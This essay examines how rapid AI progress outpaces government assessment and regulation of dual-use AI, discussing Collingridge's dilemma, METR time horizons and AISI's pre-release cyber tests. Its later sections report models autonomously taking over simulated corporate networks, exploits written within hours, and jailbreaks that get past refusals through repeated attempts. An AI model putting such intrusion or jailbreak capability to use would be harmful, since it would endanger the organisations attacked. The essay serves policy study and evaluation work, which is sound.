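# How the speed of technological change affects governments' ability to assess and govern dual-use AI

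## Dual-use technology and the problem of timing

A dual-use technology has both beneficial civilian uses and military or harmful ones. Export-control officials apply the term to machines, materials and software with both civilian and military applications. The military use can come first, as with GPS, the satellite navigation system that the US Department of Defense developed for military purposes and civilians later adopted. Scientists use the term more loosely, for research that could help treat a disease and could also help somebody build a weapon, and people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly use it in this looser sense.

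Governments want the benefits of dual-use technologies without the harms. This requires learning what a technology can do and then making rules for it, both of which take time. Much of the argument about AI policy is about whether governments have enough time to do this.

### Why general-purpose AI is a hard case

A general-purpose AI model performs many different tasks, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability developers have reached. Good and bad uses of these models often rely on the same skill, most clearly in software security.

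Some software flaws let an outsider take control of the machine. A defender repairing such a flaw and an attacker writing an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of it, both have to find the flaw and work out how the program fails. The US company Anthropic compared its frontier model Claude Mythos Preview with two other Claude models by running each once on roughly 7,000 entry points into software repositories and grading the crashes from one to five, with five meaning full control of the program. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each achieved a single crash at grade three, while Mythos Preview reached grade five on ten separate, fully patched targets. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this. The ability came with general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

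According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos model could, by June 2026, turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in hours instead of weeks. Defenders disclose flaws so that users will install the fix, but an attacker with such a model may have an exploit ready before many users have installed it.

A government can't simply forbid the harmful uses of dual-use AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that attack tools and defensive tools both rely on automated search for flaws, so a broad restriction would slow defenders and could weaken national security. It also describes how researchers took a tool meant to lower the toxicity of molecules and, with trivial changes, made it raise toxicity instead.

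Dual-use AI is also hard to govern because companies build products for healthcare, finance and education on the same few models. Some critics conclude that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, makes the usual counterargument that a developer is better placed to assess what a model can do than a downstream user, who may know less and see less of how the model works. This argument is convincing for abilities such as hacking, which a model has before anyone builds a product on it, but weaker for harms that depend on the setting, such as bad advice to a particular kind of patient.

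### Assessment and governance

Assessment means finding out what a technology can do, what harm it could cause and how well its safeguards work. Governance means the laws, orders, standards, agreements and enforcement that shape how people build and use the technology. A government can have either without the other, though discussions of AI policy tend to blur the two.

Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, makes nearly the same distinction, between knowledge and control, and gives an example of each without the other. Climate change is a case of assessment without governance. Scientists have understood its basic mechanism for more than a century, and they had confirmed that it mattered two or three decades before it reached the policy agenda. The opposite happened with "gain-of-function" experiments, which aimed to make certain highly lethal influenza viruses transmissible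 among humans or other mammals. The United States suspended funding for them while experts still disagreed about whether the danger was real. Officials could act this early because the researchers depended on public money.

A country may have an excellent AI testing institute but no power over what companies release. Another may regulate AI by statute while knowing little about what the models can do.

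### The steps of a government's response

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on how law might keep up with science. One contributor, David Rejeski, complained of an "interminably long process" that runs from identifying an issue through analysis and recommendations to implementation. For AI, dividing this process into smaller stages is helpful because different problems arise at different stages.

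1. **Notice.** Officials learn that a capability exists or soon will. This is less trivial than it sounds, since training sometimes produces abilities that even the developer did not plan.
2. **Obtain access.** Officials or outside testers get to use the model, and to see the developer's records of how it trained the model and what problems came up.
3. **Measure.** Testers establish what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold.
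4. **Decide.** Somebody with authority weighs the risk against the benefit and settles what to allow.
5. **Write rules.** Legislators or agencies turn the decision into a law, an order or a standard, with definitions that a court could apply.
6. **Enforce.** Officials check whether companies comply and penalise those that don't, including, where they can, companies abroad.
7. **Revise.** Legislators or agencies change the rule when the facts change.

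Assessment consists of noticing, access and measurement, while governance consists of rule-writing, enforcement and revision. The decision connects the two. Real governments skip steps and double back, as the influenza case shows. Revision is the step that legislators most easily forget. In an example from Marchant's chapter in the 2011 book, Congress tied a set of air-pollution requirements to one ozone standard and made no allowance for the standard to change, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically.

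### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge gave the problem of timing its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's unwanted effects, people must know that it does or will do harm, and they must be able to change it. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its consequences to justify controlling it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

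Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could have altered its design and use with little effort, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but change is hard. He attributed this difficulty to entrenchment, in which other technologies come to depend on the first, so that changing one means changing many. Parson adds that businesses and political constituencies also form around the technology and resist changes to it.

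Collingridge thought that attempts at better prediction would fail. He recommended making decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his advice, which included keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones.

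Croy makes a good objection to the remedy. Making a technology correctable costs money, and nobody can say at the start how much is worth spending. If people in 1908 couldn't foresee air pollution from petrol cars, they couldn't have budgeted for monitoring it. He also doubts that people are ever wholly ignorant of a technology's effects or wholly too late to change them. A forecaster in 1990 could say much more about the electric car than one in 1908 could about the petrol car.

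The historical record mostly supports Croy on this last point. Parson reviewed about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found many successes, often because a new technology did its damage through pollutants whose behaviour regulators already understood. But he puts AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology in a group that is harder to regulate, where one name covers many activities with different risks and a rule based on that name is likely to cover too much or too little.

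Some AI models are also easy to control for only a very short time. Once the developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it, and nobody can recall it. Much of the control Collingridge had in mind therefore ends on the day of release, when the consequences have hardly begun.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. The phrase is the subtitle of the book that Marchant and colleagues edited. Part of the claim is that science and technology have sped up. The other part, which Marchant argues in his chapter, is that legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed down. In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland writes that officials regulating information technology write rules for a "snapshot" of it, while the technology is already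 changing in ways that make their terms less accurate.

Some AI laws, for example, contain a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers can now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it works on an answer. A training threshold does not count that computation, so it may miss models it was meant to cover.

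The pacing problem concerns how fast a technology changes relative to how fast government can regulate it. If an agency needs three years to finish a rule and the technology takes twenty to change much, the lag does little damage, but if the rule takes twenty years and the technology changes in three, the rule is out of date long before anyone can apply it. Bengio and colleagues place AI firmly in the second category, because its capabilities improve noticeably from month to month while major laws typically take years.

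Adam Thierer, writing in The Bridge (2018), accepts that there is a gap between technological change and regulation, but thinks advocates of innovation are broadly right to see a "pacing benefit" in it, because it keeps outdated rules from holding back useful inventions. He cites the US antitrust case against Microsoft, which lasted so long that rival browsers made it moot. The example has limited relevance to dual-use AI, because competition could repair the harm in the browser market but can't undo a cyberattack on a hospital. Thierer still wants some oversight, through standards and guidance that agencies can change quickly.

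In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on the future of European AI policy, most respondents expected AI to outpace governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade. One disagreed, calling the idea of a lag an old argument and "not universally true". Parson's successes support that view.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared scientific account of AI. This led to the International AI Safety Reports, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The reports' central idea is the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on AI risks with little evidence and waiting for evidence until harm may have occurred. Acting early can leave a country with ineffective or harmful rules, while waiting can leave it exposed to the risks.

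Biological weapons show how difficult this choice is. The natural way to measure the danger is with an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with an AI model and with the internet alone. Running such a study on real weapons might break national security law or an international treaty, so researchers use harmless stand-in tasks. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier studies found small effects or none, while a more recent one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

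Some laws try to address the dilemma by producing the missing evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) interpret California's frontier AI law, SB 53, this way in *Trust but Verify*. The law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the means to check their claims. Later legislators can then decide with more evidence. This works only if the evidence arrives before the harm does, and economists have formally modelled how much a government should give up to wait for it.

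The pacing problem, Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma are distinct, though writers often treat them as one. Marchant and colleagues were writing about the relative speed of technology and law, Collingridge about knowledge and entrenchment, and Bengio and colleagues about a choice under uncertainty. If developers stopped improving AI models tomorrow, the pacing problem would fade as legislators caught up. Collingridge's dilemma would remain, because hospitals, banks and software firms would go on building on the existing models, which would become harder to change each year. If a parliament could pass any law in a day, it would still face the evidence dilemma, because it would not know which law to pass. Faster law-making, which people most often ask for, deals directly only with the pacing problem.

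### Speed, private leadership and competition

These ideas describe a difficulty that many technologies share, but they don't explain why it should be worse for AI than for its predecessors. One explanation is that AI develops fast, private companies lead the work, and several powers compete over it. A government needs time, information and cooperation to respond well. Fast development should mainly reduce the time it has, private leadership the information, and competition the cooperation.

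Rapid technological change leaves governments less time to assess and govern dual-use AI. If this explains their difficulties, the damage should show up in measurement, rule-writing and revision, which require long, careful work on something that isn't changing. Testers would finish with one model after its successor had come out, and legislators would define terms that engineers had stopped using.

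When private companies lead AI development, governments have less information, so their ability to notice developments and gain access to them should suffer first. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose in training and how the model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. The leading companies also use internal systems more capable than any they sell. Measurement should suffer as well, because the companies employ many of the technical experts a testing body would need to hire.

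Competition makes it harder for governments to cooperate, which is likely to affect both their decisions to regulate and their enforcement of the rules. A government that believes its rivals will not restrain their developers has a reason not to restrain its own, and a company facing strict rules may move to a country with looser ones. The experts in *Governing rapid technological change* thought it rather unlikely that governments would significantly restrict the development of larger and more capable models on safety grounds.

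These predictions can be tested. A government that led the development of a fast-moving technology should have struggled to write rules in time but had little trouble finding out what the technology could do. If its officials were as ignorant as today's, private ownership would not be the cause of the ignorance. Studying AI alone can't test the predictions, because all three conditions are present and reinforce one another. Competition increases speed, for example, when a company releases its model sooner because it fears losing customers to a rival. Separating the conditions' effects requires studying technologies that lacked at least one of them.

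## How far AI moves while a government decides

AI changes faster than law, so legislators need some idea of how far it will have advanced by the time a rule takes effect. Estimating that requires measuring the capability of models on one scale over several years. The most widely used scale is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate.

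### How METR measures time horizons

METR starts with self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task, though it has to estimate some lengths. It then has a model attempt each task six times and checks the results for cheating.

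Models usually fail more often on longer tasks. METR fits a curve to this pattern, which can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. METR estimates *h* for models released in different years and plots it on a logarithmic scale against release date. The points lie roughly along a straight line, and its slope gives the horizon's doubling time.

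A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and models usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. It always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

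GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached a little over five hours late that year. METR's tasks then became too easy to measure the best models reliably, so METR added longer ones. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

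The horizon of any single model is quite uncertain. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. In a note for METR (2026) on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves, because some errors cancel out. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible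 systematic error in the human times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

The choice of tasks and period makes a bigger difference. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate counting only from 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, while the estimate for the period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it estimated would take them eight hours or more.

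### Whether progress has sped up

These figures suggest that the doubling time has been getting shorter, but a few strong models at the end of a record can give the same impression. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, tested this more carefully in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). For each of four measures of capability, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the record. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a definite date. Epoch checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the exercise. A curve that merely fits the past well tends to do badly on this test.

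Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks; METR's time horizon; and Epoch's index of mathematics tests. On each, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for other models. Performance jumped once when reasoning models arrived, and they then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

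Progress on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suspects that developers haven't trained models for such conditions. Epoch may also have missed a change, since it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can automatically reward a model for each correct answer during training. Epoch warns that abilities harder to check may not have sped up as much.

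### Calculating the change during a delay

If the doubling time stays constant, the calculation takes one line:

doublings during a delay = length of delay / doubling time

The time horizon of the best models grows by a factor of two raised to the number of doublings. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 30-day review before a model's release spans about 0.27 doublings, so the horizon grows about 1.2 times. It grows about 10 times during a one-year rulemaking (3.3 doublings) and about 1,000 times during the passage of a law that takes three years (10 doublings).

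METR's other estimates of the doubling time give different answers:

| Doubling time | Growth in 30 days | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 1.1 times | 3.6 times | 48 times |
| 131 days (since 2023, estimated in January 2026) | 1.2 times | 7 times | 330 times |
| 3.6 months (reported in November 2026) | 1.2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 89 days (since 2024, estimated in January 2026) | 1.3 times | 17 times | 5,000 times |

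For a 30-day review, it hardly matters which of the table's estimates is right. For a law that takes three years to pass, the fastest estimate gives about a hundred times as much growth as the slowest. A slow legislature therefore faces more change than a fast one and knows far less about how much to expect.

The three-year figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast. A thousand times 27 hours is about 13 years of one person's full-time work, and nobody has tasks that could measure a horizon that long. Kwa calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last for months involve other people. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year job alone, or it might need regular feedback from a manager. The tasks behind the January 2026 figure could not have shown which.

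### What a time horizon leaves out

A tenfold longer time horizon doesn't make a model ten times as dangerous, because the damage also depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work and how well prepared the victims are. Defenders can use models with longer horizons too. Some dangerous tasks are short, so a model that answers one hard question about how to make a pathogen could do more harm than one that writes software unaided for a week.

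Time horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and operating a computer screen than for software tasks, partly because models processed images poorly. Its November 2026 update included tasks that need judgment, such as designing new tests of AI models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing a report in MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models were still improving at this work, and METR rated newer ones "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier models had been clearly below it.

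The harshest criticism is Naam's (2026) *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of using METR's measurements. But the estimation alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap, and OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's older tasks.

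How far a government should discount METR's trend depends on the danger it has in mind. Office work is full of vague instructions and unwritten context, so a benchmark of well-defined tasks will overstate how well a model can do it. Hacking is closer to the benchmark, because a computer can check whether an exploit has taken control of a program, and developers can train models on the result. A labour ministry therefore has much more reason than a cybersecurity agency to discount the trend heavily.

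The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for models than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This easy stretch probably explains some of the growth in horizons after GPT-4, but it doesn't explain the growth since early 2025, because the best models were already past it by then.

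### Fast, accelerating and unpredictable change

Discussions of AI policy often conflate speed, acceleration and unpredictability, although each causes planners different problems. Change can be fast without accelerating, and it can be fast and accelerating but still predictable.

Fast change is easiest to plan for when its rate is steady. If a government knew that horizons would double every 3.6 months, it could draft a rule for the models that will exist when the rule takes effect, and schedule revisions to match that pace. This would be expensive and tiring, but officials would know what to prepare for.

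If change accelerates, the doubling time shrinks and the simple formula gives answers that are too low. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. A year then contains 3.9 doublings, only slightly more than the 3.3 under a constant doubling time. But all the doublings together would take only 36 months (3.6 / 0.1), so infinitely many would fit into the three years it takes to pass the law. No real process can double infinitely many times, so something would slow it down first, but this calculation doesn't show what or when.

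Small disagreements about acceleration lead to very large disagreements about when AI will reach a given capability. Kwa cites a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project in which a single assumption about how quickly doublings get easier can move the first fully automated AI programmer from 2028 to 2050. The existing data don't settle the matter. Epoch AI found that several kinds of accelerating curve predicted each measure about equally well, and *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion about time horizons. AI may now be contributing to the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before.

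Unpredictable change is worse for a planner than either of these, because it makes any schedule unreliable. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a range from 15 to 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of around 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. Yet METR reported a horizon of 27 hours in November, close to her original forecast. The tasks had changed by then, so the match may be partly luck. Still, someone with excellent access to the data changed her mind substantially within two months, and a ministry relying on such forecasts would have had to change its plans too.

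The trend has also sped up since it was first extrapolated. METR's original paper projected that models would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, in 2030. At the doubling time reported in November, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to 167 in about nine and a half months, reaching one month in September 2027.

These surprises are about how fast a known quantity grows. Surprises about which abilities appear are harder to prepare for. Officials could not have used a smooth curve of time horizons to predict the month when a model would start taking over fully patched programs, as Claude Mythos Preview did. A government can shorten its procedures in response to a fast trend, but it can't plan a rule for an ability nobody has thought of.

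### Whether law has to keep up

Even if AI changes a thousandfold while a legislature works on a rule, the rule becomes obsolete only if it depends on something that has changed. A law against breaking into other people's computers covers an intruder who uses a frontier model, just as it covered one who used a modem. A compute threshold is much more likely to become obsolete, because it does not count the computation a model does while answering.

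In a 2013 article, the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses criticized the idea that law should try to keep up with technology, arguing that "technology" is a poor target for regulation. Legislators want to influence what people do and how that affects others, and devices are only one part of that. Their reasons for intervening, such as danger to health or an unfair advantage, apply to old technologies as much as to new ones. She thinks legislators should ask whether people's new abilities have exposed a problem in a particular rule, a narrower question than whether the law has fallen behind.

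Crootof and Ard's *Structuring Techlaw* defines technology to include any combination of tools, machines, products, processes and techniques that extends human capability. This covers both hammers and frontier models, so a legislator who knows only that something is a technology has little idea what to do about it.

Rules about conduct or outcomes avoid much of the difficulty. A fraud statute forbids deceiving people for money, whether by letter, telephone or synthetic voice. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that a manufacturer owed a duty of care to a woman who said she had found a snail in her ginger beer. Judges have since applied the principle to products that did not exist in 1932. Coglianese, a US scholar of regulation, advises regulators to focus on the problem they want to solve and its chain of causes. He thinks the problems new technologies bring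 resemble ones regulators have long dealt with.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and argues that, however fast technology moves, the law "must not chase it". Its reasons are that forecasts of technology are unreliable and that early laws have hidden harms, because officials may enforce them with bias and large companies may bend them to their own advantage. The record of predictions about time horizons supports the point about forecasts. But if forecasts are unreliable, nobody can be confident that existing law will cope with future AI either.

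In other cases, general rules did fail. Kaminski (2023), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, explains how this can happen. Lawmakers balance interests with a typical situation in mind. A new use of technology can change that situation and defeat the rule's purpose, even if every word of the rule still applies.

Sometimes technological change produces a new kind of actor. US libel law held publishers responsible for what they printed, but mostly not bookshops for what they sold. Then online services began to carry messages from thousands of strangers. In 1991 a court treated one of them, CompuServe, like a bookshop, and in 1995 another court treated its rival Prodigy like a publisher, partly because Prodigy had tried to remove offensive messages. This gave services a reason not to moderate at all, until Congress wrote a special rule for them in 1996. AI agents could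 cause similar trouble. Laws against hacking usually require that somebody intended the intrusion. If an agent breaks into a computer while doing an ordinary task, its user may not have intended the break-in, and a court can't convict the agent because it isn't a person.

A new harm can also fall outside a rule whose purpose plainly covers it. In 2015 the British Parliament made it a crime in England and Wales to share private sexual images without the subject's consent. The statute expressly excluded images that were sexual only because somebody had altered them. Software later made such fakes easy to produce and hard to tell from photographs, but Parliament did not make it a crime to share them without consent until 2023.

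A false assumption is the hardest of these failures to notice, because the rule's text still looks sensible. In 2019 the US government's cybersecurity agency gave federal agencies 15 days to repair critical flaws in systems connected to the internet. The directive doesn't mention AI, and it concerns conduct, much as Bennett Moses would recommend. But a 15-day deadline makes sense only if attackers usually need a good while to exploit a flaw, which is no longer true if a model can write a working exploit within hours of the flaw's disclosure.

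Rules about outcomes are also weak for dual-use AI because they mostly take effect after the damage. The threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful about losses it could afford to pay for, but gives it much less reason to guard against a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over, since it can't lose more than it has. This is the better argument for rules that apply before release, and it would hold even if AI were developing slowly.

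The objection therefore shows that not every doubling calls for a new statute. A legal duty to take reasonable care, or to keep a model from helping with a biological weapon, can remain valid through ten doublings. But somebody still has to decide what care is reasonable for this year's models, and a court or regulator can't do that if it only knows models from three years ago. Coglianese says that regulators need, above all, people who understand the new technologies and their problems. General rules shift much of the need to keep pace from the legislature to the people who test the models.

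## Why fast progress makes AI harder to test

In pre-release testing, a government or other outside body assesses a model before the public can use it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does this work in Britain. From 10 to 13 November 2026, it tested whether a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, a frontier model from the US company OpenAI, could break into a corporate network without human help. OpenAI launched the model within days, and AISI published its findings on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

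### The steps of a pre-release test

Testers can't start until the company agrees to give them access. METR says it then has to set up access controls for a model that isn't public, fix connection faults and learn how the model behaves. Testers who work with the same company repeatedly can reuse much of this work, so later setups are faster.

Testers also need good tasks, which take a long time to build. AISI's test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to take over. The range, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months. The designers had planted a weak route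 for models to find in earlier ranges, but they planted none in Zero Energy, so a model could get in only through weaknesses left by accident.

AISI built the range in advance, so those five months didn't delay OpenAI's release. But building in advance means designers have to guess how good models will be when the range is finished. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 2.6 times in five months, so a range that looks very hard when work begins may look ordinary when it ends.

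Once the tasks are ready, testers try to draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. They choose the software that lets the model run commands and see the results, then adjust the model's tools and instructions until it stops failing for trivial reasons. METR does this on a small set of practice tasks, which it keeps separate from the tasks used in the actual test. The setup can greatly affect the score. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that puts models in unfamiliar game-like environments, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, in results the ARC Prize Foundation verified in November 2026.

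Elicitation is hard to rush because nobody can tell when it is finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cites AISI's caution that the model might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompting.

The runs are cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computation to take over the network, while its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and $429. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours would take more than a week one after another, so AISI must have run several at once to finish in four days. More computers allow more simultaneous runs, but they don't make a single long run much shorter. METR's roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day, but equipment breaks or a task needs fixing, so the whole procedure takes at least one to two weeks.

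Testers usually compare a model's results with what people can do. METR times professionals on its tasks, while AISI sometimes relies on an estimate. Without a proper human baseline, it is easy to make a misleading comparison. For example, some news coverage compared GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the Zero Energy test, 5 hours and 18 minutes, with the five months that people had spent on it. As Thesis9 points out, those people were building the test, and nobody has reported how long a human team would need to pass it.

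AISI ran Zero Energy with the model's cyber safeguards switched off to measure what the model could do. To learn whether a member of the public could use that ability, testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help it should refuse. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and the company may suspend the account first, so the refusal rate alone is a poor guide to how long a determined attacker would need.

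OpenAI also tries jailbreaks from earlier testing on each new model. A computer can do this quickly, but finding a new kind of jailbreak may take an unpredictable amount of time. The safeguards can change after the test. OpenAI said it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter protections than the version AISI had tested.

Finally, testers check their results and report them. At METR, software and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review the flagged runs. A tester in a hurry could skip these checks, but would risk missing mistakes. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting a mistake in its own statistical model had lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

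Money and preparation therefore make it faster to get access to a model, run tests and repeat old ones. They help much less with designing tasks, eliciting the model's abilities and interpreting surprising results, because skilled people have to learn something new about each model. A 30-day pre-release review, such as the voluntary one in the United States, is long enough for METR's one or two weeks of work, but too short for anyone to build another Zero Energy.

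### How models outgrow tests

AISI has been replacing its cyber tests with harder ones since 2023. It began by questioning models in a chat, moved on to short hacking puzzles and then built whole networks. No model could complete AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

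Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real attack combines many. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, though it averaged 22, compared with 16 for the next best model. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, models an industrial control system. In another round of tests a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both simulations (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

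| Results reported | Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
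| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon no longer distinguish between the best models. AISI intended the Zero Energy range to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time the institute used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

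The test's conditions limit what it can show about real companies. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to watch and respond, so AISI couldn't learn whether the models would have escaped notice. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to explore but also fewer ways in. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests for models that start outside the network and models that start with a foothold.

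Before a model is released, officials mostly want an upper limit on its abilities, some assurance that it can't do a particular dangerous thing. A perfect score shows only that the model is at least as capable as the test required, which is why AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling". Failure is more informative, but it sets an upper limit only if the testers drew out the model's full ability, and they can't be sure they did.

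Tests also stop showing large differences between models when scores are near the maximum. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate outside evaluation, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual hacking tasks. The newer model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for the older one, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. A ministry with only those figures might have concluded that little had changed, but on Zero Energy one of the two models never succeeded and the other succeeded in every completed run.

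Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict AISI's findings, since the two organisations used different targets and AISI's targets had no active defenders. Officials should therefore ask what "hardened" means before they compare results.

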